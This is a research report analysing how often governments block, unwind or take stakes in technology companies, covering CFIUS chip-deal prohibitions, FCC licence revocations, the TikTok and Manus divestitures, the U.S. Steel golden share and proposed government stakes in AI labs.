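Magnachip was a South Korean chipmaker with factories in South Korea, but it was registered in Delaware and listed on a New York stock exchange. Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, agreed in March 2021 to buy it for $1.4 billion. The Treasury asked the parties to file with CFIUS, which then barred them from closing the deal while it investigated. In August, CFIUS told them that it had found national-security risks and no mitigation that would resolve them. The parties abandoned the deal in December. It is presumably one of the nine deals that CFIUS counted as abandoned for security-related reasons in 2021.

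Other Chinese buyers also withdrew. Early in 2016, Unisplendour dropped a $3.8 billion offer for 15 percent of the disk maker Western Digital rather than go through a full CFIUS review. AFP's *US moves to block Chinese purchase of German tech firm Aixtron* (2016) mentions this case. In February 2018, Xcerra, a Massachusetts maker of chip-testing equipment, and its Chinese-backed buyer ended their deal because they no longer expected approval.

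But CFIUS did not stop every Chinese purchase in the industry. In January 2018 it cleared the sale of Akrion Systems, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, to Beijing's Naura. Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* (2018) suggests that CFIUS may have cleared the sale because Akrion made equipment rather than chips. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Aixtron and Xcerra also made equipment. CFIUS does not explain its clearances, so outsiders cannot tell why it cleared this one.

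### Does Broadcom break the pattern?

Broadcom had no Chinese owner. It began in California, moved its headquarters to Singapore after a 2015 merger, and was moving back to the United States when it bid for Qualcomm, the leading American designer of mobile phone chips. CFIUS had cleared Broadcom's purchase of another American company, Brocade, in November 2017. According to Hughes Hubbard, Broadcom's plan to move back played a key role in that decision.

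Four months later, the same plan did not help Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm. The bid was hostile, meaning that Broadcom was asking Qualcomm's shareholders to replace the board that opposed the sale. Qualcomm filed with CFIUS on its own in January 2018. On March 4, two days before the vote, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the shareholder meeting by 30 days. CFIUS rarely reviewed mergers before the companies had agreed on terms, according to Bloomberg News' *Qualcomm takeover could pose national security risk* (2018). Trump prohibited the takeover on March 12. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018), also disqualified all 15 of Broadcom's potential board candidates and banned any substantially equivalent takeover.

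The stated risk did concern China. The Treasury wrote to the companies that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's long-term research, which would let China and its equipment maker Huawei lead in 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks. The letter also mentioned Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign third parties. Most of the committee's concerns were classified.

Judged by ownership, which is known before the outcome, Broadcom is an exception to the pattern. The government did fear that the deal would benefit China, but a forecaster could not have used that concern to pick out Broadcom in advance, because almost any merger of chip companies might weaken an American competitor of Huawei. Broadcom is one of only two exceptions among the eleven prohibitions, and the target itself asked the government to step in, which was unusual and probably made a block more likely.

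Foreign status still mattered, because Trump could not have issued the order if Broadcom had finished its move to the US, according to AFP's *Broadcom moves back to the US* (2018). The same managers could then have made the same bid without CFIUS having jurisdiction, though antitrust law would still have applied. Broadcom completed the move within weeks of dropping its offer.

### The rate for the sector

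From 2023 to 2025, CFIUS received 79 notices for makers of computer and electronic products, including 37 for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Two of the 79, for EMCORE and the audiovisual equipment maker Jupiter Systems, seem to have ended in a prohibition. That is 2.5 percent, about four times the rate for all notices in those years (4 of 649, or 0.6 percent). For semiconductors and other electronic components alone, the rate is 1 in 37, or 2.7 percent.

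A longer period gives a similar figure. If companies had filed semiconductor notices at the 2023–2025 pace throughout the decade from 2016, there would have been about 123, and the four chip prohibitions would be 3.3 percent of them. The assumption is rough, because the yearly count varied widely even within those three years (16, 4 and 17).

There were so few prohibitions that chance alone could change these rates a lot. Two events in 79 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3 and 9 percent.

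The larger gap in the data is that CFIUS does not break down abandoned deals by sector. Buyers abandoned 20 deals across all sectors from 2023 to 2025 over security concerns. About one notice in five was later refiled, so the 79 notices probably represent about 62 separate deals. If electronics had its proportional share of the abandonments, two or three, the government stopped about 7 percent of those deals. If all 20 were in electronics, it stopped 35 percent. The true figure is probably above 7 percent, since officials worry more about chips than most products, but the published tables do not narrow the range much further.

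The industry codes also add uncertainty, because CFIUS usually takes the code that the parties supply, and a company that designs chips or writes chip software may be listed in a category other than semiconductors. An AI developer would probably appear under software or research services, among hundreds of notices from very different companies.

### Telecoms licenses

CFIUS can act only when there is a transaction, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, can act at any time because a telephone carrier needs a license for as long as it operates. Under Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a company must have FCC authorization to carry international calls and data as a public carrier. The FCC also licenses radio spectrum and the landing points of undersea cables. It can refuse any of these licenses, attach conditions to them or revoke them later.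 An American AI developer needs no comparable license to train a model or sell it in the US.

The FCC relies on Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, for security advice on applications from companies with significant foreign ownership. The group worked informally and without deadlines until April 2020, when Trump made it a formal committee chaired by the Attorney General. It now has 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a second. Like CFIUS, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which the FCC then makes a condition of the license. It can also recommend that the FCC change or revoke a license granted years earlier.

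China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for a Section 214 license in 2011. In 2018, the executive branch recommended that the FCC deny the application, the first time it had recommended a denial on national-security and law-enforcement grounds. The FCC unanimously denied it in May 2019, finding that the company was vulnerable to exploitation and control by the Chinese government and that no mitigation agreement would solve the problem.

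The FCC then turned to carriers that already had licenses. It revoked China Telecom's in October 2021, China Unicom's in January 2022, and those of Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet in March 2022. China Telecom and China Unicom had operated in the United States for about two decades, and no sale or new application had prompted the decisions. The FCC cited the carriers' exposure to pressure from Beijing and, in China Telecom's case, breaches of security assurances it gave in 2007. A federal appeals court rejected China Telecom's challenge in December 2022.

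American applicants have faced this leverage too. Google and Facebook were partners in an undersea cable meant to link Los Angeles with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. In June 2020, Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection. The two companies dropped that link and applied again for the other routes, which the FCC later approved with security agreements, so a count of refusals would not include this case.

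Almost none of this appears in CFIUS's statistics. The committee received 24 telecoms notices from 2023 to 2025, and none led to a prohibition. That is compatible with a true prohibition rate as high as about 12 percent, but the bigger problem is that the government made its most severe telecoms decisions through a different agency.

### Removing Huawei equipment

Governments went further with Huawei by telling domestic companies what equipment they could buy. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States tightened restrictions on the chips Huawei could obtain, and British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's products. In July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had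 by the end of 2027. They estimated that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by two to three years.

Other governments acted at different speeds. Australia excluded Huawei from 5G networks in 2018, before operators had built much of them. Sweden's regulator barred it in 2020 and told operators to remove its existing equipment by January 2025. Germany waited until July 2024, when operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. In the United States, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but carriers asked for about $5 billion.

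Restrictions on telecoms suppliers are most naturally counted by country. By June 2023, ten of the European Union's 27 member states (37 percent) had used legal powers to restrict or exclude suppliers they considered high-risk, according to the European Commission. That share is far above any block rate for foreign purchases, even though it covers suppliers from a single country over only a few years. The rates are hard to compare, though, because a government makes one decision about Huawei for all its networks, while block rates count individual purchases.

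### Buyers tied to a rival state

The CFIUS tables allow a rough comparison of buyers by nationality and industry together. The last column shows the number of presidential prohibitions divided by the number of notices filed from 2023 to 2025.

| Buyers and targets | Notices | Prohibited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers, all sectors | 649 | 4 | 0.6% |
| All buyers, manufacturers | 215 | 3 | 1.4% |
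| Chinese buyers, all sectors | 92 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Chinese buyers, manufacturers | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Other buyers, manufacturers | about 195 | 1 | 0.5% |

Among purchases of manufacturers, the prohibition rate is about twenty times as high for Chinese buyers as for other buyers. The single prohibition in the last row is Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which Trump later allowed. Without it, the rate for other buyers is zero. The 10 percent rate for Chinese buyers depends on CFIUS having recorded HieFo as Chinese and Jupiter Systems as a manufacturer. Both are likely but not certain, and if CFIUS classified one of them differently, the rate would be half as high.

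The target's industry also mattered, and Chinese buyers were most likely to face a prohibition when the target made something with military uses. Chinese buyers filed about 72 notices outside manufacturing, and only one led to a prohibition, the MineOne case over land near a military base. CFIUS also let China National Chemical take over the Swiss seed and pesticide company Syngenta for $43 billion in 2016, the same year Obama blocked the much smaller Aixtron deal.

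The 10 percent may be too low for Chinese buyers in general, because it leaves out those who never bid. It may also be too high for a buyer who files before closing, because both prohibited purchases of manufacturers had already closed.

British telecoms orders show a similar difference. In December 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company whose Russian founders were under sanctions, to sell the broadband provider Upp. They set conditions but allowed India's Bharti to take 24.5 percent of BT, the former state monopoly, and Emirates Telecommunications to deepen its partnership with Vodafone. The exception was Vodafone's merger with the British mobile network of CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, which ministers also allowed with conditions. A rule that treated every Hong Kong company as a rival state's company would have predicted the wrong outcome for that merger.

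The contrast is starker in American telecoms, where the FCC ruled against all five Chinese state-owned carriers. But it decided the cases within three years, on similar reasoning and as relations with Beijing worsened, so they are closer to one event than to five independent ones. China Telecom and China Unicom had kept their licenses for nearly twenty years under the same ownership. A forecaster counting revocations against Chinese state carriers in 2015 would have found none. Ownership by a rival state made the carriers vulnerable, but the government acted only after its view of China had changed.

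## Are orders to sell or unwind a company carried out?

Governments usually get the sale they order, but it can take years, and the owner sometimes keeps part of what it was supposed to give up. We found eleven cases since 2019 in which a government told an owner to give up a technology business or site it already held. The owners appear to have complied in eight. Of the other three orders, two ran far past their deadlines, and the government never enforced the third. A forecasting question such as "Will the US force a sale by 2028?" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the government only has to order the sale or the sale also has to be completed.

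An order blocking a purchase is easy to carry out while the purchase is still pending, because the buyer can comply by not completing it. Four of the eleven presidential prohibitions concerned pending deals. Three of these deals (Aixtron, Lattice and Qualcomm) ended within about a week, and President Trump later reversed the order on the fourth, U.S. Steel. An owner who has already completed the purchase must find a buyer the government accepts, agree on a price and separate the acquired business from its own.

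| Business | Owner | Order or demand | Sale or separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | Kunlun (China) | Early 2019 | June 2020 | Sold |
| StayNTouch | Shiji (China) | March 2020 | Later in 2020 | Sold |
| TikTok's US business | ByteDance (China) | August 2020 | None under this order | Never enforced |
| Newport Wafer Fab | Nexperia (Chinese parent) | November 2022 | March 2024 | Sold |
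| Upp | LetterOne (Russian founders) | December 2022 | 2023 | Sold |
| Stake in Rain AI | Prosperity7 (Saudi Arabia) | Reported November 2023 | By November 2023 | Sold |
| TikTok's US business | ByteDance (China) | April 2024, by law | January 2026 | A year late, with 19.9% kept |
| MineOne's Wyoming site | Chinese owners | May 2024 | Probably 2024 | Probably sold |
| Jupiter Systems | Suirui (China) | July 2025 | None by late May 2026 | Court ordered a receiver |
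| EMCORE's chip business | HieFo (Chinese owner) | January 2026 | March 2026 | Sold |
| Manus | Meta (United States) | April 2026 | August 2026 | Returned to independence |

Most of the sales were quiet. Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought the dating app Grindr without filing with CFIUS. In 2019 it agreed to sell after CFIUS objected to its access to users' personal data, and an American investor group bought the app for about $600 million. No president signed an order, so Grindr is not among the eleven prohibitions. A president did order the sale of StayNTouch, which makes hotel software, and the American hotel company MCR bought it within the year.

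President Biden ordered the owners of MineOne to sell a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the mine was within a mile of a strategic military installation. CleanSpark, an American mining company, had agreed to buy the site a few days before the order. The sale appears to have gone through, but its completion date is unclear.

According to press reports in November 2023, the Biden administration made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian startup designing AI chips, after a CFIUS review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also an investor in Rain AI.

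### TikTok

ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing with CFIUS and merged it into TikTok the following year. CFIUS opened a review in 2019. On August 14, 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok in the United States and to give up its data on American users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025).

Trump had also tried a faster route a week earlier, using an emergency-powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to ban dealings with TikTok. The Commerce Department prepared to stop app stores from carrying the app. Two federal courts suspended the ban because the law exempts the exchange of informational materials, and Biden revoked the ban in June 2021.

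Trump's order to sell formally stayed in force. ByteDance challenged it in November 2020 as a taking of property without compensation and a breach of due process. Both sides then asked the court to pause the case, and it was still paused in December 2024. China had also put export controls on social media algorithms, which the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) dates to the same month as the order. Under those controls, ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok's most valuable component without Beijing's consent.

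In April 2024, Congress instead passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture" by January 19, 2025. The ban could therefore take effect without ByteDance's cooperation. A divestiture qualified only if the President found that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app and that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including over the recommendation algorithm. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if binding sale agreements were in place.

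The Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned two days before the deadline. TikTok disappeared from American app stores for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, a law review article. Trump took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although there were no binding agreements for a sale. He extended the reprieve four times that year. The Attorney General assured Apple, Google, Oracle and others in letters that the government would not enforce the law. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the legal theory behind the letters would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers.

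The last extension ran until January 23, 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the deal closed the day before. A new American joint venture now runs TikTok in the United States. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX own 15 percent each. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the share of affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors at nearly a third.

ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the TikTok venture, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. It still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, which retrains that copy on American data. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that ByteDance's side of the business still runs e-commerce and advertising, and advertising is how TikTok makes its money.

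Much of the venture resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 proposal to store American data in the United States under an independent board and let officials examine its code (Fortune, 2026). The main difference is ownership, so six years of orders, lawsuits and legislation transferred most of the shares but much less of the technology.

The government and investors in competing companies disagree about whether ByteDance complied. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture works independently of ByteDance, relying heavily on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. The White House budget office then lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices in August (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). The investors had sued the government in March. In their *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*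 (2026), they ask to add a former TikTok employee who describes continuing operational ties with ByteDance. The government planned to seek dismissal.

A 2024 forecast that ByteDance would sell a majority stake in its American app was right, though the sale came a year later than predicted. ByteDance probably still has ties to the app, even though the President has certified that it cut them. The law let the President decide whether it had, and he had spent a year declining to enforce that law.

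### Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems is a small American company whose video-display equipment goes into military and critical infrastructure systems. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought it from Taiwan's Foxconn in 2020 without filing with CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing in 2024 and found that a listed Chinese military company indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. On July 8, 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

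Suirui missed the deadline even after CFIUS extended it. In February 2026 the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under the 1988 CFIUS law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms but argued that CFIUS had denied it due process by giving it only a summary of the unclassified evidence. The department replied that the court had no power to hear that defense.

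The court rejected both the department's argument about its powers and Suirui's defense on the merits. It found that CFIUS had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence behind them, and that Suirui had been able to respond. Both sides accepted that courts cannot review the President's finding of a security risk. On May 26, 2026, the judge ordered control transferred to a receiver, who runs the company under the court's direction while the case continues. At the end of May, almost eleven months after the President's order, Suirui had still not sold the company.

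The receivership matters for forecasts because it shows that the government can take management away from an owner who stalls and leave the sale until later. This comes close to seizure as defined at the start, but the receiver answers to a judge, and the government had this power only because a foreign buyer was involved.

### Manus

Manus is the clearest case involving an AI company. China gave the order, and an American company, Meta, had to obey. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. It runs on Western language models and does not train its own, so it is not a frontier lab. Its founders started the company in China, then moved it to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and closed the Chinese offices. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

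Chinese officials opened a review within weeks. They also barred the two cofounders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-sentence statement and told the parties to withdraw.

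O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes Meta's purchase as the first completed deal that China has ordered undone under its 2021 foreign investment review rules. The law firm says officials probably chose those rules over others they had considered because export controls and data rules could not undo a change of ownership, and an antitrust case would have taken longer and required published reasons. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, which let officials treat the business as Chinese despite its Singapore registration.

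Meta and Manus separated faster than ByteDance and TikTok did, although compliance had looked difficult because Manus staff had joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had already been paid. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its employees to stop using Manus, and that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

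On August 11, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete data that some users had created since Meta bought the company on December 29, and gave them until August 23 to copy it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It is less clear who paid for the company, how much Meta recovered, and whether the founders can now travel.

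Meta had said the purchase complied fully with the law. China had no direct power over a Californian company or its Singaporean subsidiary, but it did have power over the founders. Meta also earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from advertisers based in China, which may have made it want to avoid a long dispute.

### How many orders worked, and why

We count eight of the eleven orders (73 percent) as carried out. The TikTok law and the Jupiter order (18 percent) missed their deadlines by months or more, and the government in practice dropped the 2020 TikTok order (9 percent). If we count only the cases where a completed sale is well established, which leaves out MineOne and Manus, the share falls to six in eleven (55 percent). With so few cases, eight in eleven is compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 94 percent.

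The list probably understates how often owners comply, because it will include those who go to court but may miss those who sell quietly during a confidential CFIUS review. EMCORE's buyer sold in about two months, while the sale of Newport Wafer Fab took sixteen, so a forecast that an order will be carried out within a year should have a lower probability than one with no deadline.

A government can enforce an order more easily when it has power over something the owner cannot do without. StayNTouch, MineOne and EMCORE's factory were all in the United States. So was Jupiter, which is why a judge could put it under a receiver. TikTok's algorithm was in China, where Beijing could forbid its sale. Manus was abroad, but its founders were in China. Power over an AI company's people may be as useful for enforcing an order as power over its servers.

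Political bargaining caused most of the TikTok delay after 2024. By then the courts had upheld the law, and the companies that had to obey it were American. But TikTok had about 170 million American users, and the President wanted a deal that kept it running. Few people outside the industry would have noticed if StayNTouch had closed. A well-known AI lab would have far more users and political allies than StayNTouch, so an order against it would be more likely to end in a negotiated compromise.

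An order is also harder to carry out once the buyer has integrated the company, though this seems to matter less than the other two factors. ByteDance had moved Musical.ly's users to TikTok two years before Trump told it to undo the purchase, so there was no separate company left to sell. Meta had owned Manus for only four months and could still split it off as a working product. An order can return a company to its founders and require the deletion of data, but it cannot remove what the former owner's staff, such as Meta's engineers, learned about the product.

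## How often do governments take shares or veto rights in companies?

Between January 2025 and early November 2026, the US government announced 48 deals that give it shares, or something close to shares, in private companies. It had almost never made such deals outside crises before. Only the golden share in U.S. Steel gives officials a broad veto over a company's business decisions. No frontier AI lab had announced a transfer of shares to the government by early December 2026, although OpenAI had reportedly offered one.

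Unlike an ordinary share, a golden share typically doesn't entitle its holder to any of the company's profits. It gives the holder a veto through a clause in the company's charter that bars certain actions without the holder's consent. Other shareholders can outvote a government that owns 10 percent of the ordinary shares, but no majority of them can override the veto, which still applies if the ordinary shares change hands.

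### U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025, after CFIUS sent him a split recommendation. The companies sued, arguing that his reasons were political. Trump had also opposed the deal during his campaign, but in April he told CFIUS to review it again. On June 13 he allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The $14.1 billion purchase closed five days later.

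Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), affirmed Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but added that conditions could deal with the threat. The deal is still prohibited unless the companies sign the agreement and keep complying with it, so a breach could bring the prohibition back.

Nippon Steel's promises when it acquired US Steel included about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and a board with a majority of US citizens, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*. The government also received a golden share that lets it appoint one director. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global said the share includes no equity. US Steel needs the government's written consent for ten kinds of decision, and Techdirt reproduces the list from the charter.

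| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Change its charter | No end date |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No end date |
| Close, idle or sell a plant, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control | June 2027 for Granite City, June 2035 for the others |
| Depart from officials' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
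| Make a material acquisition of an American competitor or a competitor of its suppliers | No end date |
| Let its average prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
| Accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Make material changes to its US sourcing of raw materials and steel, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |

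Any action the company takes on these matters without consent is legally void from the start. The clause sets no standard for refusing consent, so officials do not have to show that a decision would harm national security. This consent right is much stronger than an ordinary mitigation agreement, under which the government has to find a breach and then penalize it. It would probably count as control under the test that CFIUS applies to foreign investors.

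The charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In a letter of November 20, 2025, Trump (2025) delegated them to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. Trump also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Carlson (2025), in *A Golden Share and an Order to Unwind*, had described that seat as one for an independent director.

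Hunton calls the golden share unique in CFIUS practice and warns that it may not be representative, because the sale was so politically charged.

### Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for about $8.9 billion. The price of $20.47 a share was about 17 percent below the market price. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

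The government paid for its Intel shares without new money from Congress. About $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from a Pentagon program for secure chips. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

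The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon program. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 percent. The warrant makes a sale of the factories more expensive for the other shareholders but doesn't forbid it.

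By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, nearly five times what the government had paid.

### The other American stakes

The US government publishes no consolidated account of its holdings, so the best public list is a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. In April 2026, CFR's *How the Government Invests* counted 16 deals, nine of them in critical minerals. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies*, a post on the investor's blog moeonmargin, uses the tracker and company filings to break down the 26 deals announced by late May.

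| Sector | Deals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | 9 | MP Materials (July 2025), Trilogy Metals (October 2025), USA Rare Earth (January 2026) |
| Quantum computing | 9 | IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven others (all May 2026) |
| Semiconductors | 2 | Intel (August 2025), xLight (December 2025) |
| Steel | 1 | U.S. Steel (June 2025) |
| Nuclear power | 1 | Westinghouse (October 2025) |
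| Munitions | 1 | L3Harris's rocket-motor business (winter 2025–26) |
| Other | 3 | Includes health care and infrastructure |

The terms of government stakes vary widely. The Defense Department took 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, and promised to buy all the magnets from its new plant for ten years. It paid $35.6 million for 10 percent of Trilogy Metals and can buy another 3.75 percent at one cent a share. The government can force Westinghouse to sell shares to the public if the company's value passes $30 billion.

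The tracker had reached 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July 2026, according to CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. Hillman reports in *Washington's Growing Portfolio* that it had reached 48 deals worth $30.3 billion by early November. The government was making deals faster, but the 18 new ones were much smaller, averaging about $200 million each compared with $8.9 billion for Intel.

These counts cover announced deals, some of which may never close. The nine quantum deals began as letters of intent. So did seven deals with companies that supply the AI industry, including the chip startup Extropic, according to Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies*.

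Forty-eight deals in just under 22 months is about 27 a year. Before 2025 the rate outside emergencies was close to zero. The Energy Department did get warrants in Tesla with a 2010 loan, but lost them when Tesla repaid early. RSN's *$10 Billion and Counting*, which reprints a New York Times analysis, calls such stakes incredibly rare. Including emergencies would make the earlier rate much higher, because the Treasury bought shares in about 700 banks in 2008 and 2009. The new deals are unusual because no financial crisis prompted them.

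### Golden shares in Europe and China

European governments began using golden shares when they privatized state companies. Britain started in the early 1980s and kept them in dozens of firms, including the airport operator BAA and the engine maker Rolls-Royce. Most of these shares limited how much one investor could own or required the government's consent to sell major assets. They therefore protected mainly against takeovers, unlike the U.S. Steel share, which also covers prices and wages.

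Governments rarely use these vetoes publicly. In 1989 British ministers gave up their golden share in Jaguar, a year before it was due to expire, so that Ford could buy the company. But Portugal used its veto in June 2010 to stop Portugal Telecom from selling its stake in the Brazilian operator Vivo to Spain's Telefónica, even though most shareholders had voted for the sale. Eight days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Portugal's special rights in the company were unlawful. The companies agreed on a higher price within weeks and the sale went ahead.

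The court had been ruling against such rights since 2000, usually because they discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. By the end of 2012 it had decided such cases against nine countries and ruled against eight: Italy, Portugal, France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece. Belgium won because its ministers could object to a decision about gas pipelines and related assets only after it was made, within a short deadline, and with reasons that a court could review. The French government, by contrast, could refuse large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf Aquitaine without any published criteria.

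European golden shares became less common because of a treaty that doesn't bind the United States, so their decline is weak evidence of what will happen to American ones. British governments of both main parties have kept golden shares in Rolls-Royce and the arms maker BAE Systems since the 1980s.

China, by contrast, has taken golden shares in companies that had always been private. State-backed investors buy about 1 percent of an internet company's operating subsidiary and receive a board seat and sometimes a veto. In 2020 one paid about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) for 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. That investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content. Another bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors. Press reports describe similar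 stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou.

The Chinese cases show that a government can get a say over an information business for very little money. They are hard to count because the shares are held in subsidiaries and outsiders rarely learn when a director has used the veto. Chinese companies already depend on the state for licenses, so it is hard to tell how much control the 1 percent stake adds.

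### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, which would give the government votes, board seats and probably control.

On June 5 Trump confirmed that he was considering government stakes in the leading AI labs. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He also said that he and Bernie Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics. According to a CNBC report cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher 2026), officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a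 year, and OpenAI would donate the shares. Trump was still pursuing stakes on June 22, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale 2026).

The Financial Times reported in early July that Altman had suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. He wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic did not join the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake.

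| Proposal | Size | Votes and board seats | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% of large AI companies | Yes | Not law |
| Trump | Unspecified | Unspecified | No deal announced |
| OpenAI | 5%, ideally from every leading lab | Unspecified | No deal announced |

Trump has talked about other stakes that did not lead to a deal. In June he suggested that the government take 15 percent of the planned merger of the railroads Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern. Union Pacific's chief executive replied that the company did not need anybody's help (Blum 2026, *Union Pacific CEO responds to Trump idea for U.S. stake*). Trump also talked about rescuing Spirit Airlines, which then went bankrupt. A president's remark about a stake is therefore only weak evidence that the government will take one.

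The existing deals also suggest that the labs are unusual candidates for government stakes. Hillman told Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, that most of the deals are in sectors that matter strategically and that private investors are not funding enough. Frontier AI clearly meets the first criterion but mostly fails the second, because the labs have raised enormous sums privately. Hillman has described a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to show investors, before a stock market listing, that the government is on his side.

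The government also had more leverage in the earlier cases. Intel was waiting for federal money, Nippon Steel needed a president's permission, and Lithium Americas, a mining company, gave up shares when it restructured a federal loan. An American lab that raises its money privately needs none of these, but it may need other things from the government, such as contracts or permission to export its models, and officials could ask for shares in return.

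None of the five leading American labs has announced a government stake in the nearly two years since January 2025. That is about ten company-years, far too few to show that the annual probability of a stake is low. The OpenAI version of a stake would probably give the government little formal power, because a 5 percent holding would be far from control unless it came with special rights.

### Do stakes let governments direct companies?

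The clearest evidence that governments can use these rights to change a company's decisions comes from U.S. Steel's Granite City plant in Illinois. In September 2025, less than three months after the company's sale closed, U.S. Steel told the plant's 800 workers that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and said he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) takes this account from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

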